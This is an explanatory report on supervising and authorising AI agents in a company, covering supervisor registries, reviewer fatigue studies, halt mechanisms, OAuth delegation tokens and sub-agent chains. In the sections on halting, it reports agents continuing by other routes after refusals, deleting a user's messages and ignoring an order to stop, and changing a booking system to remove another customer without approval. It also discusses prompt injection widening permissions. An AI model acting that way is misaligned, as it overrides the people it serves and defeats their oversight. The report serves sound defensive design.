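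The other roles need handovers too. If Maya leaves, someone must find the recurring jobs she set up and cancel them or assign them to a colleague, whose spending limit may be lower than hers. If the developer leaves, the company needs another person who understands the instructions. In each case, the company should add the new name to the registry with a date and keep the old one. Otherwise, an auditor who looks up a May order in October will find only the supervisor who started in September.

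### Departments and supervising agents

IMDA's advice allows an agent's ID to be linked to a supervising agent or a department instead of a person. *When AI Starts Acting*, a commentary on IMDA's framework by the consultancy Code Partners, says the framework ties each agent's ID to a human supervisor, which is stricter than IMDA's wording.

The entry for each price-comparison sub-agent can reasonably name a supervising agent instead of a person. The purchasing agent creates thousands of these sub-agents a year, each for a single job, and naming the head of procurement beside every one would add no information. This works if an auditor can trace each sub-agent to the purchasing agent and then to a person, and if stopping the purchasing agent also stops its sub-agents. Software can check the first condition at registration by following the links and rejecting any entry that doesn't lead to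 a person.

The arrangement is no longer defensible if a sub-agent keeps running after the company retires the purchasing agent, or if the links end at an agent rather than a person. Accountability requires a party that can bear consequences, and a company cannot discipline a program. Beyer (2026) argues in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* that most identity systems authenticate software without a durable link to the human who authorised it. A company can add that link in its own registry, but it has to do so deliberately.

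Making a department responsible for an agent, rather than one person, keeps the agent covered when someone resigns. It also suits agents that run at night or across time zones. But each member may assume a colleague is watching. Entra lets a company make a group the sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's powers, and it allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent. An agent with 100 sponsors would meet the requirement even if none of them were paying attention to it. A duty rota fixes most of this problem. The registry lists the department, the rota lists one person for each shift, and the auditor can look up who was on duty when the agent placed an order.

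### How much one person can review

A named supervisor is useful only if that person can supervise. Suppose the company now has 40 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, and the head of procurement answers for all of them. Reviewing those 20,000 daily actions at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

Thirty seconds is a fair middle estimate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) timed people approving agents' actions and found a median decision time of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took only about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the daily total would fall to 44 hours, still far more than one person has.

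The supervisor could instead check a random 1% of the actions, or 200 actions, in 100 minutes. But if five of the day's 20,000 actions are harmful, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is only 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. A 50% chance would require checking 13% of the actions, which would take about 22 hours, and a 95% chance would require checking 45%, which would take 75 hours.

Random sampling is better at finding faults that recur. If the agents take five harmful actions every day, a daily 1% sample has an even chance of including at least one within 14 days. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, samples the work of its IT helpdesk agent. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a selection of the agent's simplest tickets, such as password resets. Errors in these tickets are reversible, so the company can tolerate finding them late, but a payment to a barred supplier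 may be harder to undo.

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action in a long agent task "impossible by construction". Code Partners calls IMDA's own framework an excellent guide for a company's first few agents but "a dangerous map for your thousandth", because it assumes more human attention than companies have.

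### How people approve agents' actions

The calculation above assumes that a reviewer who sees a harmful action recognises it, which is often untrue. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable in the past. After an agent has placed 500 correct orders, for example, its supervisor may stop checking them closely.

The largest recent experiment comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, can ask users to approve each command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and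 about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval prompts with the checker, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers were also guarding a test environment rather than their own work, which could matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks suited to their expertise, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The head of procurement, who knows the suppliers and has a budget to protect, would probably do better than 13.6%.

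Hossain and colleagues changed what reviewers could see. Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Some violations were visible only in the agent's earlier steps. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks harmless, so reviewers can't detect the problem from the final request alone.

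| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

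Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in an experiment where half the requests were unsafe. Real violations are much rarer, which makes them easier to miss.

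Yan tested people without a software background, who are closer to Maya. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and sent the doubtful ones to the participant, including all seven, but participants still approved 46% of the seven. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. For example, 84% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though 43% let it read their private messages. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is not a good measure of whether supervisors are in control.

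Evidence from real workplaces is less clear-cut but supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not directly measure its quality.

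Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users may have replaced routine approvals with watching the agent and stepping in. That could be a better use of their time, provided they are still watching when something goes wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

If most people would have approved the bad order, it seems unfair to blame the person who did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system and the organisation behind it.

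In Elish's account, automation takes over most of the control and leaves a person to monitor it and step in when it fails. When an accident happens, investigators and the public look for someone who could have acted differently, and they find the operator. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, but the automation's design had made such errors more likely.

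Agent identity records could make this worse. Before the company had a registry, nobody could say who was responsible for the chair order. Now the registry lists the head of procurement, and the log may show that person's approval at 14:02, eight seconds after the request appeared. The record is accurate, but it omits that there were 400 other requests that day and that the screen didn't show the supplier's status. An auditor who looks only at the name will blame the head of procurement for a failure that came mainly from the workload and the screen.

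Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find the same imbalance in current products. They argue that responsibility for oversight falls almost entirely on users, who lack the tools to do it. Users also have to oversee the agent while doing their own work. Every minute Maya spends checking the agent delays her chairs. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseeing an agent erodes the skills required to oversee it. A buyer who stops comparing suppliers because an agent does it will gradually get worse at noticing a strange choice.

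Companies still have reason to name supervisors. The head of procurement agreed to use the agent and could have asked for a lower spending limit. Naming someone may also improve the checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But Elish's argument undermines the inference that someone was at fault because they were the supervisor. A fairer test is whether a competent person with the same workload and the same screen would have caught the order. If not, the auditor should ask who assigned 40 agents to one supervisor. The registry could record that decision, along with the number of agents and the hours set aside for supervising them. The company may be liable whether or not the supervisor was at fault, and whatever the registry contains.

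### Asking for approval less often

The most common response to the workload problem is to require human approval only for actions that matter. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users may add their own, such as any purchase above a certain amount. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by security agencies from several countries, adds that designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who manipulated it could switch off the check.

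Suppose 400 of the 20,000 daily actions spend money, delete data or send something outside the company. Reviewing all 400 at 30 seconds each takes 200 minutes, twice as long as reviewing the random sample. If the five harmful actions are among the 400, the supervisor sees all five, while the random sample had a 5% chance of including one.

Dayos shows how a company might choose the 400. It scored each type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer's approval. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve before the agent acts. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

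People who see fewer prompts do not necessarily make better decisions. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, while the people asked to approve every action saw 18. Yet they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which prompts they saw. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject only 3% of prompts about single commands but 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject a plan just because they want a different approach, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans.

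Checkpoints also miss harm that builds up over several ordinary steps, as in the invoice example. Hossain and colleagues found that when a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with their best screen and the same number with a plain log.

Fixed rules should settle some decisions without involving a person. The company already has a list of barred suppliers, so its order system can reject any order to a supplier on the list. IMDA prefers such limits to instructions that an agent might ignore. The supervisor is then left with cases that need judgement, such as a supplier that is not barred but has suddenly doubled its prices.

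### Checking the supervisor

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework recommends that companies measure how well people supervise their agents. One measure is the override rate, or how often a person rejects or changes what an agent proposes. A very low rate may mean the person is approving everything by reflex. Another measure is response time, since very quick answers may indicate fatigue or too much trust. IMDA also suggests looking for supervisors whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

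Both measures are easy to misread. A supervisor who approves 97% of requests may be careless or may have a good agent. Response time can rise even as review becomes less careful. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became fewer and shorter. The submissions were probably waiting in a longer queue, but someone tracking only response time would have thought review was becoming more careful.

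The company could test this more directly by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. It would occasionally insert a fake request that the supervisor should refuse, such as an order to a barred supplier, and make sure that approving it has no effect. If the supervisor catches 18 of 20, the company has some evidence that the supervisor checks requests before approving them. If the supervisor catches only three, the company should first reduce the number of requests or improve the screen. Using the score mainly to discipline supervisors would recreate the crumple zone, because they would take the blame for problems in the approval process.

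Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with training people to recognise their own fatigue and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. The head of procurement, for example, could practise by choosing a supplier by hand every week.

### The power to halt

A supervisor needs to be able to stop a bad order, and refusing one request may not be enough. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. Some products are designed to try another approach after a block. When Anthropic's checker blocks a command, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue, and it returns to manual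 approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Looking for another way is often helpful in programming, but a purchasing agent that cannot order from a barred company might try a reseller that stocks the same company's chairs.

Telling an agent to stop may not work either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and continue after she told it to stop. A reliable way to stop an agent therefore has to act on something outside the model, such as the agent's permissions in the order system.

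Entra gives sponsors part of this power. They can disable an agent's identity, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which records a September correction to Microsoft's documentation. This limit makes sense because stopping an agent is usually safer than restarting one, and a technical person should check the agent before it restarts. But owners are optional, so a sponsor who stops an agent on a Friday evening may have to wait for an administrator to re-enable it, which could make the sponsor hesitate to stop it. Naming a technical owner who is on call would remove the problem.

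A halt also has to come in time. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for a user. Without the user's approval, it changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agent could not reverse this, and disabling it afterwards would not have restored the customer's place. For actions like these, a delay is more useful than an off switch. Maya's company could hold each order for an hour before sending it to the supplier, so the supervisor has time to cancel it.

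Supervisors are also sometimes asleep or on holiday. IMDA recommends denying an agent's actions by default when the human who should approve them can't be reached. The chairs would then arrive a day late, which is a minor problem. For an agent that keeps a warehouse's refrigeration running, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing, so the company would need a deputy on call and a safe setting for the agent to fall back to.

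Finally, the supervisor must be free to use the switch. If the head of procurement halts all 40 agents over a suspicious order that turns out to be legitimate, the company may lose a morning's work. A manager who treats the halt as a mistake will teach the supervisor to wait for certainty next time, and by then the order will probably have gone out.

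## Recording what a person has authorised an agent to do

The company has recorded who supervises `purchasing-17` and that Maya asked for the chairs, but not what she allowed the agent to do. If she had asked for twenty chairs and the agent had bought thirty desks, an auditor would need a record of what she had authorised to tell whether the agent had exceeded it. The usual starting point for such a record is OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to a person's accounts.

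### How OAuth works

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains OAuth with the example of a calendar service that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller could give the service their airline password, but the service could then also cancel flights. With OAuth, the traveller logs in to the airline and approves a request to read the itinerary. The airline's authorisation server then issues a token, a string of characters that the calendar service attaches to each request. The token only allows the service to read the itinerary.

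OAuth also lets access continue while the user is offline, which suits an agent that works overnight. The token has to identify both the user and the agent to avoid the ambiguous logs that borrowed logins produce.

### Exchanging Maya's token for a joint one

An extension to OAuth can produce such a token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a procedure in which a program trades one or two existing tokens for a new one. For the chair order, it could work like this:

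1. The purchasing agent sends the company's authorisation server a "subject token", which represents Maya, and an "actor token", which represents the agent. It also names the system it wants to use and the permissions it wants.
2. The server authenticates the agent, for example with its SPIFFE certificate. The standard lets companies skip this step, but then anyone who stole Maya's token could trade it for others.
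3. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that this agent may act for Maya. Her token can include a field called `may_act` that names `purchasing-17`.
4. The server applies the company's policy. It may refuse the request or grant fewer permissions than the agent wanted.
5. The server returns a new token, usually with its lifetime in seconds. If the permissions differ from those the agent requested, the server must list them.

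The new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.mayas-company.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.mayas-company.example",
  "sub": "maya@mayas-company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://mayas-company/ns/procurement/sa/purchasing-17"
  },
  "scope": "catalogue:read order:create",
  "nbf": 1791986100,
  "exp": 1791989700
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. The main `sub` field (for "subject") names Maya, and `act` (for "actor") names the agent. The `scope` field lists the permissions. The last two fields give the start and expiry times, 13:55 and 14:55 on 14 October 2026, in seconds since 1970. When the order arrives at 14:02, the order system can log that `purchasing-17` placed it for Maya.

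An impersonation token is the same except that it has no `act` field. The server can issue one when the agent presents only Maya's token. Because the server can still limit it to one system and one hour, an impersonation token is much safer than lending the agent her password. But the log can't show whether Maya or the agent acted, just as if she had shared her login.

A server that receives both tokens may not issue a joint one, because Jones and colleagues leave that choice to the server's policy. Other systems may also put the agent's name in a different field. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards define no consistent way to represent the actor across several common types of token. The company should therefore run a test order and check that both names appear in its log before relying on it.

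The exchange also does not require Maya to have seen the agent's name. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a proposal for agents acting on behalf of users, would have added the specific agent to the request the user approves, but the draft has expired.

Cancelling Maya's original token does not automatically cancel the new one. If she logs out at 14:00, the agent can keep ordering until 14:55 unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation.

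### What a useful record contains

The token makes a poor permanent record. It expires within an hour, and it contains neither the purpose of the purchase nor a spending limit. The company should keep a fuller record of each grant and put that record's number in the token. The purchasing agent's two kinds of work would produce quite different entries:

| Field | Chair order | Nightly stock check |
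|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Maya | The administrator who set the schedule |
| Agent | `purchasing-17` | `purchasing-17` |
| Acts for | Maya | Nobody; it uses its own standing authority |
| Purpose | Twenty office chairs for the third floor | Find supplies that are running low |
| Permitted actions | Read catalogues, request quotes, place one order | Read stock levels |
| Limits | $5,000 in total; no barred suppliers | No orders |
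| Start | 14 October 2026, 13:55 | 1 September 2026 |
| Expiry | 14:55 the same day, or after one order | 30 November 2026, unless someone renews it |

An auditor needs the "acts for" field to know which arrangement the company intended when a token has only one name. If the agent works on its own authority, its token has the agent in the main `sub` field and no `act` field, but an impersonation token also has only one name.

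In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe tokens that an administrator assigns without the consent of any end user, which they consider suitable for automation inside a company. The administrator is the grantor of this standing authority. The expiry date matters more for these grants because nobody is waiting for the result, so people are less likely to notice when the job is no longer useful.

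The record should specify which actions are permitted. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Maya may want the agent to read the prices her company has negotiated with one supplier, but not to send them to a rival supplier when requesting a quote. An entry such as "use supplier data" would not distinguish reading the prices from sending them.

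Limits are only useful if something enforces them, and a label such as `order:create` doesn't specify an amount. Liu and colleagues attach a small set of machine-readable conditions to the token. In their example, an agent may add an item to a shopping cart if it costs $50 or less, and the shop's server checks this condition at each request. The conditions can make a token too large to send with a web request, so Liu and colleagues suggest storing them elsewhere and including a link in the token.

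A limit on each order would still let the agent place three orders of $4,900, so the company needs to cap total spending or the number of orders as well. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends such caps because they also reduce the damage when a cancellation arrives late.

### Three tokens and a plain-language request

South and colleagues propose a version of OAuth designed for agents, with three tokens:

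- The user's ID token identifies the person and is the same kind that everyday logins use.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. It refers to the other two tokens and can include the goal, the limits, an expiry time and an address for cancelling it.

Listing an agent's limitations can help prevent mistakes. For example, a doctor's agent that can read text but not watch video might log in to a patient portal with basic credentials, miss a specialist's video assessment and make a recommendation without it. If the portal had received a list of the agent's limitations, it could have prompted a human to review the video.

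The person signs the delegation token, whereas in an ordinary token exchange the authorisation server signs the new token. Someone who broke into the server could issue a token naming Maya but could not forge her signature if her signing key was stored elsewhere, such as on her phone. The company would have to give every employee a key and replace lost ones.

South and colleagues acknowledge that users may also have to sign in separately for each service the agent uses, and that the login provider can track the agent's activity across those services. Both problems are smaller inside one company, which usually has a single login system and already keeps its logs.

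Their second proposal addresses how Maya would specify the limits. She is unlikely to write access rules, but an instruction in ordinary English is too imprecise to enforce, so South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the instruction into rules. In their example, a user lets an agent read from and write to the folders for "projectAlpha" but not financial folders. The model lists the project's folders, adds a rule that denies access to one called "financials2023", and shows the result to the user. The user then corrects and approves it.

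The rules mainly cover resources, such as folders, databases and tools, because ordinary software can reliably enforce limits on them. If a prompt injection later causes the agent to try to open the financial folder, the file system still blocks access.

Tasks are harder to translate into rules. Suppose Maya writes, "Buy chairs for the third floor, but nothing from suppliers we've barred." If the order system has only a "furniture" category, the closest rule would also allow desks. The model might also copy today's list of barred suppliers into the rule, which would then miss a supplier the company bars next week. A rule that checks the current list at each order would avoid this problem, which South and colleagues call contextual drift.

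Maya's review may not catch such mistakes. South and colleagues accept that users can miss subtle translation errors and that longer policies are harder to check, and they leave the reliability of the translation for future work. Showing her examples would probably help more than showing her the rule. If she read "This would allow a $4,900 order for desks", she could see the problem without knowing the rule language. The model that writes the rules should also be separate from the agent that reads suppliers' web pages, so that an instruction hidden there cannot widen the agent's permissions.

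### Nobody can grant more than they hold

IMDA's human ceiling limits what Maya can grant to what she holds herself. The simplest way to enforce it is to allow only what appears in every relevant list of permissions:

**Effective permissions = Maya's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions ∩ this grant**

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". For spending limits, it means taking the lowest. Because Maya's director also uses the agent, the order system accepts orders of up to $50,000 from it. Suppose that the agent can now read supplier contracts too, which the director may see and Maya may not. Even if Maya's grant covered everything she could give, the result would be:

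| Action | Maya | Agent | Agent acting for Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read catalogues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order furniture | Up to $5,000 | Up to $50,000 | Up to $5,000 |
| Read supplier contracts | No | Yes | No |
| Approve a colleague's leave | Yes | No | No |

The intersection is stricter than IMDA's wording. IMDA limits the permissions that a user sets, but it also lets an agent have permissions that come with its role. An administrator, not Maya, gave the agent access to the contracts. If Maya asks what is in one and the agent tells her, she obtains information she may not see, even though she granted the agent nothing beyond her own rights. Applying the intersection to every request prevents this.

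The order system also needs to use Maya's current limit. If the company cuts it to $2,000 at 14:00, a system that relies on a limit attached to the 13:55 token will still accept the $4,900 order at 14:02. Looking up the limit for each order takes slightly longer but avoids the problem.

Sometimes the intersection is too strict. Maya may need to know whether a supplier is barred even though she isn't allowed to read the legal file that explains why. The agent could reasonably check the file and answer only "yes" or "no". That check would need a separate permission under the agent's own standing authority, and the record should show it as separate. IMDA calls its ceiling a rule of thumb, which leaves room for such exceptions.

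If the chairs cost $6,000, the agent needs a grant from someone with a higher limit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that can send an approval request to a person's phone while the agent continues with other work. The director could approve the purchase that way. The record must name the director as grantor, because otherwise it would show Maya granting $1,000 more than her limit.

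### One agent, two users and a shared memory

The intersection works for one person at a time, which is also the case OAuth's designers had in mind. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the chat.

Memory can cause the same leak even if the two users never share a conversation. On Monday, the director asks the purchasing agent to compare two suppliers' contracts. The agent reads them, finds that one supplier gives a confidential 20% discount, and saves this in its memory. On Tuesday, Maya asks which supplier is cheaper, and the agent mentions the discount.

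Neither request exceeds the ceiling. The director had the right to read the contracts on Monday. On Tuesday the agent read only its own memory, so the contract system had no request to refuse. Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem in which saved results remain available after the right to see their source has ended. If the director lost access to the contracts on Wednesday, the discount would still be in the agent's memory.

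The simplest solution is a separate memory for each user, but the agent would then be less helpful, since it could not warn Maya that a supplier had been late delivering to the director. Alternatively, the system could label each saved item with its source and check the current user's rights before the agent reads it. Zhou and Zhang's survey covers several methods of controlling information in this way, but these methods depend on accurate labels. A summary based on a public catalogue and a confidential contract would need the contract's label, so Maya could lose access to more and more of the memory.

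In a group chat, the agent would have to use only information that everyone present may see. If an intern joins the director's chat, the agent can no longer discuss the contracts there. This rule is safe, but the director may find it so limiting that they move to a private chat. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents acting for several parties need ways to negotiate and obtain consent as a group. Such methods could settle what the group shares, but they would not give the director the right to share a contract that the supplier expects the company to keep secret.

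Maya can also influence the director's purchases. Suppose she tells the agent to prefer a certain supplier, and it saves the preference. The director later asks for $40,000 worth of desks, and the agent orders them from that supplier. The token correctly names the director and the agent, and the order is within the director's limit. But Maya has influenced a purchase eight times her own limit. Recording who supplied each preference would let the approval screen show the director that this one came from Maya.

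### What a consent record does not prove

A grant is easier to defend if the company can show that Maya agreed to it. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a signed consent record to the token. Suppose Maya types "get twenty decent office chairs, nothing too expensive". The authorisation server displays "Order 20 office chairs for up to $5,000", and she clicks "Allow". The record would contain the displayed text, the type of confirmation, the time and the server's signature.

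The signature shows that the server recorded a click. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not independently prove that the user consented, because the same server displays the request and signs the result. An intruder who controlled the server could invent the whole exchange. They suggest adding the user's own signature where a company needs stronger proof, much as South and colleagues do with the delegation token. The confirmation types that Liu and colleagues list also include "implicit consent", so a company should check the type before treating a record as proof that someone clicked.

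Even a real click does not show that Maya understood the request. In the part of Yan's experiment where people set their own rules in advance, the simulated assistant carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request. Users had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. A consent log would have recorded the 133 approvals accurately, but it could not have shown whether a user welcomed the extra help or clicked without thinking.

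Repeated approval is also weak evidence that a person has given standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, concludes that permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. If Maya approves the same supplier ten times, the company should ask her before turning those approvals into a standing permission.

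A vague instruction can also leave it unclear whether the grant covered what the agent did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that such instructions give agents more discretion over how they carry out a task, and so more room to depart from what the user expected. Liu and colleagues propose recording how much the system interpreted the user's words, on a scale of "none", "low", "medium" and "high". Turning "buy cheap headphones" into a $50 limit counts as "medium", while turning "plan my trip to Tokyo" into flight and hotel bookings counts as "high". Maya's "nothing too expensive" would probably be "medium". An auditor can use the rating to decide where to look for misunderstandings, but it does not show whether one occurred. The signature on the consent record does not cover the rating, so an auditor should read the rating from the original token, which is signed separately.

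The steps an agent takes can be as contentious as the result. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an agent tries to book a restaurant and gives the user's address to the first provider it tries. The booking fails, but that provider now has the address. Maya's agent could similarly send her budget to five suppliers while looking for quotes. Her instruction, "Order 20 office chairs", does not show whether she agreed to that.

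The barred supplier is an easier case. The order was outside Maya's grant, even though the text she approved did not mention suppliers. Zhou and Zhang define a grant as part of the user's own authority, within the organisation's policies. Maya had no authority to buy from a barred supplier, so she could not have given it to the agent, whatever text she approved.

No such rule would help if the agent had bought twenty stools at $245 each from an approved supplier. Whether a stool is a "decent office chair" depends on what Maya meant, and the best way to find out is to show her the stools before paying. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with two signed records. The first contains the user's general instruction, and the second contains approval of the specific purchase. For tasks the user authorised in advance, the agent can produce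 the second record itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the first. If Maya authorised the purchase this way and her only conditions were "office chairs" and "$5,000", the agent might still buy the stools.

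## Following authority through a chain of sub-agents

Maya's grant names one agent, `purchasing-17`, but other agents do part of the work on her order. `purchasing-17` uses a sub-agent, `price-compare`, which finds that one supplier publishes its catalogue only in German. `price-compare` then calls `translate-3`, a translation agent that another department runs. When `translate-3` tries to open the catalogue, the catalogue system has to decide whether to let it in. An auditor may later ask how Maya's authority reached an agent she had never heard of. The sequence of grants that links Maya to `translate-3` is a delegation chain.

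### Nested actor records

The agents can build this chain by repeating the token exchange that put Maya's name and the purchasing agent's name in one token. The purchasing agent sends its token to `price-compare`, which presents it to the company's authorisation server with proof of its own identity and gets a new token back. `translate-3` then does the same with the token it receives from `price-compare`. At each exchange, the server can move the previous agent one level deeper in the `act` field. The last token might look like this:

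```
{
  "iss": "https://login.mayas-company.example",
  "aud": "https://catalogues.mayas-company.example",
  "sub": "maya@mayas-company.example",
  "scope": "catalogue:read:supplier-88",
  "nbf": 1791986220,
  "exp": 1791986520,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://mayas-company/ns/languages/sa/translate-3",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://mayas-company/ns/procurement/sa/price-compare",
      "act": {
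        "sub": "spiffe://mayas-company/ns/procurement/sa/purchasing-17"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The main `sub` field still identifies Maya. The outermost `act` identifies the agent now making the request, and the innermost `act` identifies the agent that acted first. The token is valid for five minutes, from 13:57 to 14:02.

An auditor can read the whole path from this one token, but the catalogue system is not allowed to use most of it when deciding whether to grant access. In section 4.1 of the token exchange standard, Jones and colleagues require a service to base that decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. They describe earlier actors as "informational only".

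Suppose the security team learns that an attacker has tampered with `price-compare`. Under the standard, the catalogue system can't reject a token for having `price-compare` in its history, or enforce a rule such as "no more than two sub-agents deep". The authorisation server has to make these checks during the exchange. When `translate-3` requests its token, the token it presents still lists `price-compare` as the current actor, so the server can refuse. This is reasonable, since a token would otherwise work at one service and fail at another that interpreted its history differently. But if the server exchanges tokens without checking the chain, no other system will check it.

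The nested record also lacks much of what an auditor would want, since its entries contain only identities. Jones and colleagues exclude start and expiry times from the `act` field. The auditor can see that `price-compare` came before `translate-3`, but not when it received its authority or what it was allowed to do. McGuinness adds that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors, so the record may not show which names belong to AI agents rather than ordinary programs.

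The names are only as reliable as the server that wrote them, since the agents do not sign their own entries. *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, a technical note, points out that the actor's name is "just a string". If a different agent presented a stolen token, the service could not tell. The remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key that its rightful holder must use with it, but this protects only the current actor's entry.

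Servers may also handle the history differently. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard permits nested records but sets no common rules for preserving, extending or checking them. It proposes six profiles, including ones that show the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. With an agreed profile, a service that received a token naming one actor could tell whether the chain was short or the server had hidden the rest.

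### Narrowing authority at each step

`translate-3` needs to read one catalogue. If it received everything Maya gave the purchasing agent, a hidden instruction in the German text could make it order chairs. Scope attenuation prevents this by letting each grant narrow the authority passed on but never widen it:

| Grant | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya to `purchasing-17` | Read all catalogues, request quotes, place one order | $5,000 | 14:55 |
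| `purchasing-17` to `price-compare` | Read all catalogues, request quotes | $0 | 14:10 |
| `price-compare` to `translate-3` | Read supplier 88's catalogue | $0 | 14:02 |

The rule extends the intersection that limited the purchasing agent to Maya's own permissions. An agent at the end of a chain may do only what every grant above it allows:

**Permissions after n grants = grant 1 ∩ grant 2 ∩ … ∩ grant n**

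If an attacker tricks `price-compare` into adding "place orders" to the last grant, `translate-3` still can't order anything, because `price-compare` had no such permission to pass on.

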